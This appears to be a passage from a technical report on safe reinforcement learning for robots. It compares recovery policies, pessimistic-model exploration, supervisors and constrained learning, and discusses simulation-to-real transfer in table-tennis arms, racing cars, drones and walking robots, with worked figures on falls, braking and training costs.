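With a delay of a tenth of a second, braking ten times as hard allows only 24% more speed. The air-muscle arm has slow valves, so a software shield would have to leave a wide margin. The opposing muscle does not need that margin for its first resistance, because it is already taut. Büchler and colleagues therefore have a good case for leaving safety rules out of the algorithm on their own arm, but the case is weaker for a motor-driven arm that brakes hard within a hundredth of a second.

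### Handing over to a recovery policy

One corrected action may not save a walking robot that has started to topple. A *recovery policy* takes over for as many steps as it needs. In *SafeExplorer*, which uses this approach on simulated robots, training proceeds as follows:

1. People define a safe region by how far the robot's height and tilt may be from those of its upright pose.
2. Inside the region, the policy that is learning controls the robot.
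3. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery policy takes control until the robot is back inside or has fallen.
4. The region grows during training, so the learning policy gradually has to handle more by itself.

The handover creates a problem for PPO, which assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action. If the recovery policy saves the robot, ordinary PPO adjusts the learning policy for actions it didn't choose. The method in *SafeExplorer* therefore uses only the steps inside the region to improve the learning policy directly. It still counts what happened after a handover, so an action that led to a fall gets a low score. It also trains the learning policy to copy the recovery actions, but only those from successful rescues.

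This approach requires substantial prior knowledge, because someone has to supply a recovery policy that can already save the robot and a rule that activates it early enough. The rule is easy to get wrong. In one simulated two-legged walker, 61% of the falls under the original rule happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. The robot's height could collapse while its measured distance from the upright pose stayed within the rule's growing limit.

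### Exploring with a pessimistic model

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a slow but safe policy. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy take over only where a learned model predicts that this is safe enough.

1. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state. Where they disagree, the software treats the prediction as uncertain.
2. Before each action, the software adds the cost so far to the cost it predicts if the robot takes this action and then follows the safe policy. It adds a further charge for uncertainty.
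3. If the total is below the limit d, the robot takes the new action. Otherwise the safe policy acts.
4. After the episode, the networks learn from the new data, and the new policy practises inside the model before the next real trial.

Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has used 4, and the networks predict 3 more. In a familiar place, the uncertainty penalty might be 2, so the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. In an unfamiliar place, the penalty might be 5, which brings the total to 12, and the safe policy takes over. As data from nearby places bring the networks' predictions closer together, the penalty falls and the same action can become acceptable.

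During practice in the model, a handover to the safe policy ends the episode, and the new policy receives only the reward the safe policy would have collected from that point. Training therefore favors faster routes that do not trigger a handover. The new policy also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, since caution alone would keep it on routes already explored.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of possible models and requires a policy to meet the cost limit in every one. If five models predict costs of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12 for a fast route and the limit is 10, the method rejects the route because one prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is 5.6. The method also replaces the exploration bonus with a requirement that each trial be informative enough. Exploration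 stops when no safe policy can meet that requirement.

Both methods mathematically guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. This guarantee requires strong assumptions: the robot's behaviour is smooth, its difference from the starting model has a known bound, and at least one starting policy is safe under every model within that bound. Because the limit applies to expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

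The number of models shows how far the theory is from practice. For a small allowed failure probability δ, the bound that Vignola and colleagues use is approximately

M ≈ ln(1/δ) · e^(n(B²/2 + φ))

where n is the number of quantities that describe the robot's state, B bounds the error of the starting model, and φ grows as the closest sample has to match the real robot more exactly. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 5%, M is about 490,000. With n = 8, it is about 80 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and find that far fewer models work in practice. For complex robots they use a group of neural networks, as Wendl and colleagues do, and the guarantee then supports the design without certifying the actual program.

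### Tests on real robots

Both teams tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and the cameras that track the car made this harder. Collisions counted toward a limit according to the car's kinetic energy on impact, so a hard crash used up more of the limit than a light touch.

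Wendl and colleagues began with a cautious policy trained in a physics-based simulator of the car. Across five repetitions of the training, the final policy earned on average about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the cost stayed within the limit throughout. They repeated the experiment with a starting policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, roughly ten minutes of data, and again improved the reward without exceeding the limit. The simulator-trained policy had driven the car during the recording, so the second experiment also depended on the simulator.

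Vignola and colleagues also began with recorded drives, and they gave the policy the last five measurements so that it could allow for the delays. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. When they trained it with the limit applied only to the average prediction, the car incurred higher costs. This comparison is useful evidence because it tests two versions of the safety rule on the same real car.

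Both teams report averages over a few runs, so neither result shows that every trial was free of crashes. Small cars can also keep learning after hundreds of collisions, as Stachowicz and colleagues' car did, so a failure of the safety method might have done little damage to the car in this test. A stronger test would use a machine that a single crash could destroy.

Benjamin Evans and colleagues used a *supervisor* on a small racing car. Before each action, the supervisor checks whether the car would still have a safe way to continue, and substitutes a safe action if not. The policy learned on the real car without earlier training in simulation, and they report no crashes. The supervisor needs a map of the track and a model of how the car moves. Earlier cars of this kind typically drove at 2 metres per second, while Hildisch and colleagues' car exceeded 6.5 metres per second. A car that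 can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 cm to stop from the lower speed and 4.2 metres from the higher one. A supervisor for the faster car would therefore have to check much farther ahead and depend more on its model of the tyres.

Air hockey sets a harder problem for an arm, because the mallet has to move fast while staying flat on the table. Puze Liu and colleagues developed a method called ATACOM that builds this rule into the actions. Suppose that turning one joint by a small amount raises the mallet by 0.6 times that amount, and turning another raises it by 0.8 times. If the joints always turn in the proportion 0.8 to −0.6, the changes cancel:

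0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0

The policy then decides only how far to move the joints in that combined direction, so even a random action leaves the height unchanged. The real arm has more joints, and the proportions in which they move change with its posture, so the software continually recalculates them. It handles limits such as the edge of the table by adding variables that measure how much room is left.

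ATACOM can work with a model-free learner, and Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on a real air-hockey arm. This makes their experiment, which combines a fast arm with a safety rule in the software, the closest counterpart to the table-tennis experiments. ATACOM suits air hockey because people can describe the shapes of the arm and table exactly. Using it on an air-muscle arm would also require knowing which pressures produce the chosen joint motion, which Büchler and colleagues could not model well.

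### Results from simulation alone

Much of the evidence for safe exploration comes from simulated robots, which can fall thousands of times. In *SafeExplorer*, each number is an average of ten training runs. The last column also includes falls during the recovery policy's training.

| Simulated robot | Falls with ordinary PPO | Falls with recovery | Reduction | Reduction counting recovery training |
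|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is fairer for a laboratory that has no recovery policy yet. A second project with the same robot could reuse the policy and get closer to the larger reduction. Even then, 830 falls would be a lot for a real Go1, and the 16 million training steps would take about 89 hours at 50 commands a second. *SafeExplorer* presents the method as a better way to calculate policy updates and does not claim that it is practical on hardware.

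A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. The two-legged walker fell 37,954 times with ordinary PPO. With a recovery policy that prevented 97% of imminent falls in tests, it fell 9,634 times, but its reward was a quarter lower. With one that prevented 72%, it fell 120,080 times and hardly learned to walk.

Repeated handovers help explain the jump. If an episode contains ten handovers and each rescue succeeds independently, a recovery policy with a 97% success rate per rescue gets through all ten 74% of the time, while one with a 72% rate does so only 4% of the time. The experimenters suggest measuring the recovery policy's success rate before training begins. On a real robot, that test would itself cause falls unless the robot hangs from a support.

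The learning policy can also come to depend on the recovery policy. When the better recovery policy was switched off after training, the walker's reward fell from 636 to 260. The ant was affected much less. A laboratory that plans to remove the recovery policy after training would have to test for this dependence separately.

Constrained learning did badly on the harder robots in the same study, where the limit was 0.05 falls per episode. The table shows the fall rates near the end of training for PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the penalty weight λ, and for CPO (*constrained policy optimization*), which is designed to keep each policy update within the limit.

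| Simulated robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Ant | 0.103 | 0.326 |
| Unitree Go1 | 0.956 | 0.377 |

With CPO, the Go1 fell in almost every episode, at 19 times the permitted rate. Over all of training, it also fell more than twice as often as with ordinary PPO, which has no such limit. The researchers were comparing CPO and PPO with their own method, but they gave both the same number of steps and some extra data processing that should have helped them.

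*CRAX* gives a broader and more impartial comparison. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. They counted a final policy as safe if its cost stayed below 25 per episode.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks won, out of 24 | Tasks where it was safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
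| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price λ | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts λ more responsively | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Tells the policy how much budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

A method won a task if it earned the highest reward while staying safe. No method was best in every respect. P3O won most often but broke the safety limit in more than a quarter of the tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian was the safest but rarely earned a high reward. The ranking also depends on tuning. On a block-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

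These scores are a poor guide to what would happen to hardware. Each run used 500 million steps. At 100 commands a second, that is about 58 days of continuous motion, over 300 times as much as one table-tennis experiment. In tasks where each violation counts as 1, a "safe" policy may also break the rule up to 24 times per episode, which could be acceptable for briefly exceeding a speed limit but hardly for hitting a wall.

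### Can a robot recognize danger without meeting it?

In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández point out that a learner with no prior knowledge has to enter unsafe states before it can recognize them. Vignola and colleagues agree that the problem can't be solved without assumptions, because nobody can certify a policy as safe if the robot might respond to it in any way at all. Safe exploration methods address this problem by giving the learner prior knowledge.

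| Method | What people supply before learning |
|---|---|
| Constrained learning | A cost signal and a limit |
| Safety layer | Data on how actions change the danger signal |
| Barrier-function shield | The limits, the available braking and the delay |
| Recovery policy | A controller that can save the robot and a rule for calling it |
| Pessimistic model | A safe starting policy and a bound on the model's error |

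Constrained learning needs the least prior knowledge, but unlike the other methods, it has to experience harm in order to measure it. The others need information about the danger before learning starts. A model can come from physics or a data sheet, which is easy for a joint limit but difficult for a foot slipping on gravel. Demonstrations show the robot safe places but not where the danger starts, so a cautious learner has to stay close to them. Recorded data may include that boundary, but *SafeExplorer* points out that collecting it also involves failures.

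A safe starting policy is easy to find for some robots. An arm bolted to a table can usually stay still, and a car can drive slowly. A drone in the air or a robot halfway through a step has no such option. Even for an arm, staying still works as a fallback only if the arm can stop from its current speed, so braking distance still matters. In a simulated driving task, Wendl and colleagues tried simple braking as the fallback. It kept the cost within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that could already reach a goal.

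The objection is weaker when a danger also comes in mild forms. A joint can hit a padded stop at 50° per second without breaking, and the software can record a penalty for the impact and use it to predict what would happen at 500° per second. This is one way a tough body and a safety algorithm can work together, since the body survives the first mistakes and the algorithm can learn from them. It does not help with hidden wear such as a fraying cord, because the software has no penalty to record until the cord snaps.

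## Training in simulation to spare the robot

A robot that learns without prior knowledge has to encounter danger before it can recognize it. In a simulator this is harmless, because a virtual arm that hits its joint stop starts the next episode undamaged. Researchers can let a policy make its worst mistakes there and move it to the real machine after training. How much this protects the machine depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

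### From simulator to robot

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, using measurements of friction, motor strength and similar quantities.
2. In each episode, the software draws some of these quantities at random from a range around the measured values. This is called *domain randomization*.
3. The policy trains in the simulator, often on thousands of virtual robots at once.
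4. Researchers run the finished policy on the real robot. If it works without further training, they call this *zero-shot transfer*.
5. If the robot behaves differently from the simulation, they correct the simulator with real data and train again, or they *fine-tune* the policy by continuing its training on the robot.

The stopping formula shows why randomization matters for safety. Suppose a policy earns more reward the later it brakes. In a simulator where the joint brakes at α_sim, it may learn to start braking at the last possible moment. If the real joint brakes at only α_real, it hits the stop at

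v = ω√(1 − α_real/α_sim)

where ω is its speed when braking starts. At 400° per second, a real joint that brakes 1% less strongly than the simulated one hits the stop at 40° per second, and one that brakes 10% less strongly hits it at about 126°. Small errors matter because the policy has learned to leave no margin.

If the simulated braking strength varies down to 20% below the measured value, a policy must allow 25% more braking distance to always avoid the stop. It can then handle a joint that is 10% weaker than expected, but it moves somewhat more slowly than it could if the joint is as strong as measured. Randomization varies only what the simulator models, so it does not prepare a policy for an unmodeled fault such as a loose screw.

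### Google's simulated player of 2020

Gao, Graesser and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm only in simulation in *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their most successful method, evolutionary search, makes random changes to the policy network's weights, plays whole episodes with each changed network, and shifts the weights toward the changes that earned more reward. It doesn't add new random noise to each command, so it would shake a real motor less than ordinary exploration.

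This method used 22.7 million ball throws, about 1,500 times as many as the smash experiment. At the air-muscle arm's pace of 15,000 strokes in 14 hours, that many throws would have taken about 2.4 years. Even if only 1 stroke in 10,000 broke something, the arm would have broken about 2,270 times. PPO, the algorithm that learned to smash, used 1.1 to 1.2 million throws, which would take about 45 days at the same pace.

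Because virtual collisions can't damage the robot, the policy could learn from penalties for them. The researchers subtracted reward when the arm hit itself or the table, held the racket too low, came close to a joint limit, or exceeded limits on speed, acceleration or jerk. The results table shows how often the policies returned balls on the forehand side.

| Method | No penalties | All penalties |
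|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 89% | 90% |
| PPO, small network | 22% | 33% |
| PPO, medium network | 70% | 50% |
| PPO, large network | 70% | 62% |

Büchler and colleagues left safety penalties out of their reward partly because they feared the penalties would make the stroke worse. These results somewhat support that fear for PPO with larger networks, but not for evolutionary search. The penalties also made the motion smoother in every row.

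The evidence against action filters is stronger. Filters lowered the evolutionary policy's success from 90% to between 79% and 88% on forehand balls. On balls across the whole table, the one filter tested lowered success from 48% to 8%. The policies with and without filters received the same amount of training, so the filter may have slowed learning rather than made a good stroke impossible.

### What Google kept on the real robot

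Four years later, in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) put simulation-trained policies on a real six-jointed arm that slides along two rails. They trained each of their basic forehand and backhand policies for about 2.4 billion simulated steps. If each step corresponds to one of the robot's 50 commands a second, each policy trained for the equivalent of about a year and a half of continuous motion.

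The team also needed realistic shots for the simulator. They began with 40 minutes of play between people and 480 balls from a launcher, and trained policies to return the same balls in simulation. The robot then played against people, and their shots were added to the next round of training. After seven rounds over three months, with more than 50 opponents, the team had collected about 14,200 rally balls. This play wore the real arm, but the arm was running trained policies rather than random commands.

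The robot still learned a little during matches. It had 17 finished policies for different strokes. After each shot, the software adjusted its preference for the policy it had just used, depending on whether the ball landed. This let the robot explore by choosing among strokes that researchers had already tested, without adding noise to the motors.

The robot won 13 of its 29 matches. It won all of its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against stronger players. Its average return speed ranged from 5.1 to 6.8 metres per second depending on the stroke, well below the 10 metres per second that counts as a smash.

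The real robot still had three protections: a fixed rule that kept the racket from getting too close to the table, a protective stop that could halt the arm mid-point, and staff who stood by during matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues call the racket rule necessary to protect the equipment, but it made the robot miss low balls with underspin, and skilled opponents exploited this. Moving the training into simulation therefore did not remove the need for a safety limit or prevent that limit from weakening the robot's play.

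The results for individual strokes suggest why the team kept the rule. One fast forehand landed 73% of balls in simulation but 33% in matches, although the opponents' harder shots explain part of the difference. An error of a few centimetres in the racket's height could break the racket, which is worse than losing a point because the ball landed that far off.

### Faster drones and stronger players

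Simulation is especially attractive for racing drones, because they cannot stop safely in mid-flight while a person corrects them. The fast-learning drone described earlier flew at 7.3 metres per second, and a crash at that speed has the same energy as a fall from 2.7 metres. Swift, a 2023 racing drone that did most of its training in simulation, raced against human experts. D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe its performance as champion-level but note that it flew a fixed track known in advance. A fixed track is easier to simulate, because the simulator has to be accurate only for the turns and speeds on that track.

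In table tennis, the strongest results come from Ace, an eight-jointed robot built by Sony AI. According to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*, its control system is based on model-free reinforcement learning. NDTV's *This Robot Can Defeat Elite Table Tennis Players In Real Time* reports that it practised in thousands of simulated games. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) adds that it beat professionals in December 2025 and March 2026. These matches are good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can play at a high level on a real arm, but they do not show how much the arm wore or which limits protected it.

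A humanoid has more places where the simulation can be wrong. In *PACE* (2025), a Booster T1 with a policy trained entirely in simulation hit 29 of 31 table tennis balls but returned only 19. *PACE* attributes the gap between simulation and the real robot partly to the ankles, which have a different linkage on the real robot, and partly to motor and contact effects missing from the simulator. An ankle error of 1° moves a racket held a metre above the ankle by about 1.7 cm. That spoils a return, and a similar error could make a barely balanced robot fall.

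### The best simulated policy came sixth

Lupu and colleagues, who built the Open Ant, also tested how well simulated training carried over to the real robot. They trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation without domain randomization. Each policy had the equivalent of about 13 hours of practice, so training them all on one real robot would have taken three and a half years.

They then chose ten policies with simulated speeds spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that was fastest in simulation came only sixth on the robot.

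One reason is that picking the highest score also picks out lucky errors. Suppose each policy's simulated speed is its real speed plus an independent simulator error, and both follow bell curves. A policy's expected lead over the average on the real robot is then

real lead = simulated lead × V_real/(V_real + V_error)

where V_real is the variance of the real speeds and V_error the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a policy that leads by 4 cm per second in simulation should lead by only 2 on the robot. Comparing more policies makes it more likely that the winner owes its place to an error. Training has the same effect, since it keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

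Each policy had only one ten-minute run, so chance may account for some of the reordering. Lupu and colleagues also number the ten policies from 1 to 11, so the exact ranks are slightly uncertain.

The result still matters for safety, because a team that wants the best policy has to try several on the hardware. Some of the slower policies got tangled in the robot's cables much more often, which could pull out a plug or strain a leg. Speed in simulation is also a poor guide to heat, which Lupu and colleagues list among the effects that are hard to model. A policy could walk quickly in simulation but overheat a knee motor on the robot.

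The football-playing humanoids had a similar problem with impacts. They learned in simulation, and the researchers only realized that the simulated training should penalize high torque after knee gears broke on the real robots.

### Soft bodies are hard to simulate

The features that protect an air-muscle arm also make it difficult to copy in software. Besides the hysteresis and drift described earlier, its cords rub by different amounts in different postures. Low weight makes any error in the model more important. For a single joint with inertia I, a torque error of Δτ causes an error in the angle after one simulated step of

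Δq = Δt² × Δτ/I

where Δt is the length of the step. Halving the inertia doubles the error. Suppose the torque is wrong by 0.1 newton-metres and the inertia is 0.05 kilogram square metres. After one step of 2 milliseconds, the angle is off by less than a thousandth of a degree. If the same error continued for a second and nothing pulled the joint back, it would grow to 57°.

Schneider and colleagues first tried a conventional formula for the muscles and cords of PAMY2, the sturdier air-muscle arm. Even with 37 parameters fitted to real data, the formula was much less accurate than a neural network trained on the same recordings. The network estimates each joint's torque from recent commands and angles, and an ordinary simulator uses that torque to calculate the next angle. Training reduces the difference between the calculated and recorded angles, so the robot needs no torque sensors.

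They also made it harder for the policy to exploit mistakes in this model. They trained five versions of the network and picked one at random for each simulated step. The reward included a penalty that grew as the five torque estimates differed more, which discouraged motions that the model did not predict reliably. Without this penalty, the real arm did worse at table tennis, though the results on two other tasks were mixed.

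A weaker penalty on abrupt commands made the real arm worse at all three tasks. The policies became jittery, and the simulation was less accurate for jittery motions because the recordings contained few of them. Such a penalty can therefore protect the robot both by reducing wear and by keeping the policy to motions that the simulator models accurately.

Contact is harder to learn this way. Schneider and colleagues say that contact-heavy tasks may need recordings that include contact. The real robot would then have to push against things, and perhaps hit them, before the simulated training could start.

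Real data can also correct the simulation of the robot's surroundings. In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (2026), policies hit and returned more balls when a model fitted to real data, rather than the simulator's physics, predicted the ball's flight. Recording a ball's flight puts no strain on the robot, so this is one of the safest corrections to make.

### Fine-tuning starts at full speed

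When a policy transfers poorly, further practice on the robot can help. Gao, Tebbe and Zell (2021), in *Optimal Stroke Learning with Policy Gradient Approach for Robotic Table Tennis*, trained strokes in simulation and then retrained them in three real settings. An earlier Google robot needed six hours of real practice to learn to rally with one person. D'Ambrosio and colleagues say it also forgot some of what it had learned in simulation, because one person plays a narrower range of balls. For these reasons, they avoided fine-tuning their own robot's strokes.

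Fine-tuning needs fewer trials than learning from scratch, but each one may be more dangerous. An untrained policy often moves clumsily and aimlessly, while a policy trained in simulation can swing at full speed on its first stroke on the real robot. If every stroke had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, 15,000 strokes of learning from scratch would have a 78% chance of at least one failure, and 1,000 strokes of fine-tuning would have a 10% chance. But if each fine-tuning stroke were 15 times as risky, the two approaches would be about equally likely to cause damage.

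A team can reduce this risk by starting with low speeds and little exploration noise, or by adding a support such as ToddlerBot's elastic ropes.

Fine-tuning is still used for fast robots. In August 2026, a team from Tsinghua University combined it with simulation to prepare an AgiBot A3 humanoid for a table-tennis contest in under a month, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026). The robot won its group but lost in the knockout round. Some team members played against it in motion-capture suits for six or seven hours a day to collect data, so the team still used the real robot heavily.

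### How many failures does simulation really prevent?

Simulation probably spares the robot fewer trials than the millions run in simulation suggest. Researchers have little reason to limit virtual strokes, so they choose methods that use a lot of them. Google's simulated training with PPO used over a million throws, but the air-muscle arm learned to return balls with the same algorithm in under 16,000 strokes. The tasks and rewards differed, so the comparison is rough, but a team without a simulator would look for a method that needs fewer trials.

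Training in simulation still greatly reduces how long PAMY2 has to run. Schneider and colleagues recorded 1.4 hours of motion, while learning on the first air-muscle arm took about 14 hours. For a simpler task, moving the arm to a target position, 33 minutes of recordings were enough. The recorded motions were also gentler than those of a policy learning to smash. One model can be used for several tasks until wear makes it out of date, whereas learning on the hardware usually requires a new run for each task.

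When a robot learns on hardware, friction, heat and worn cords affect the policy's results even if nobody has modeled them. This is an advantage only if the robot lasts long enough to learn from these effects and if they change the reward.

Most teams can combine simulation with training on real hardware. Lupu and colleagues tested 100 groups of settings for SARSA(λ) in simulation, ten times each, before using the algorithm to teach the real Open Ant to walk. Those 1,000 simulated runs spared the robot many poor runs, although it learned its walking policy only from real experience. The smash experiments instead combined a real arm with simulated balls.
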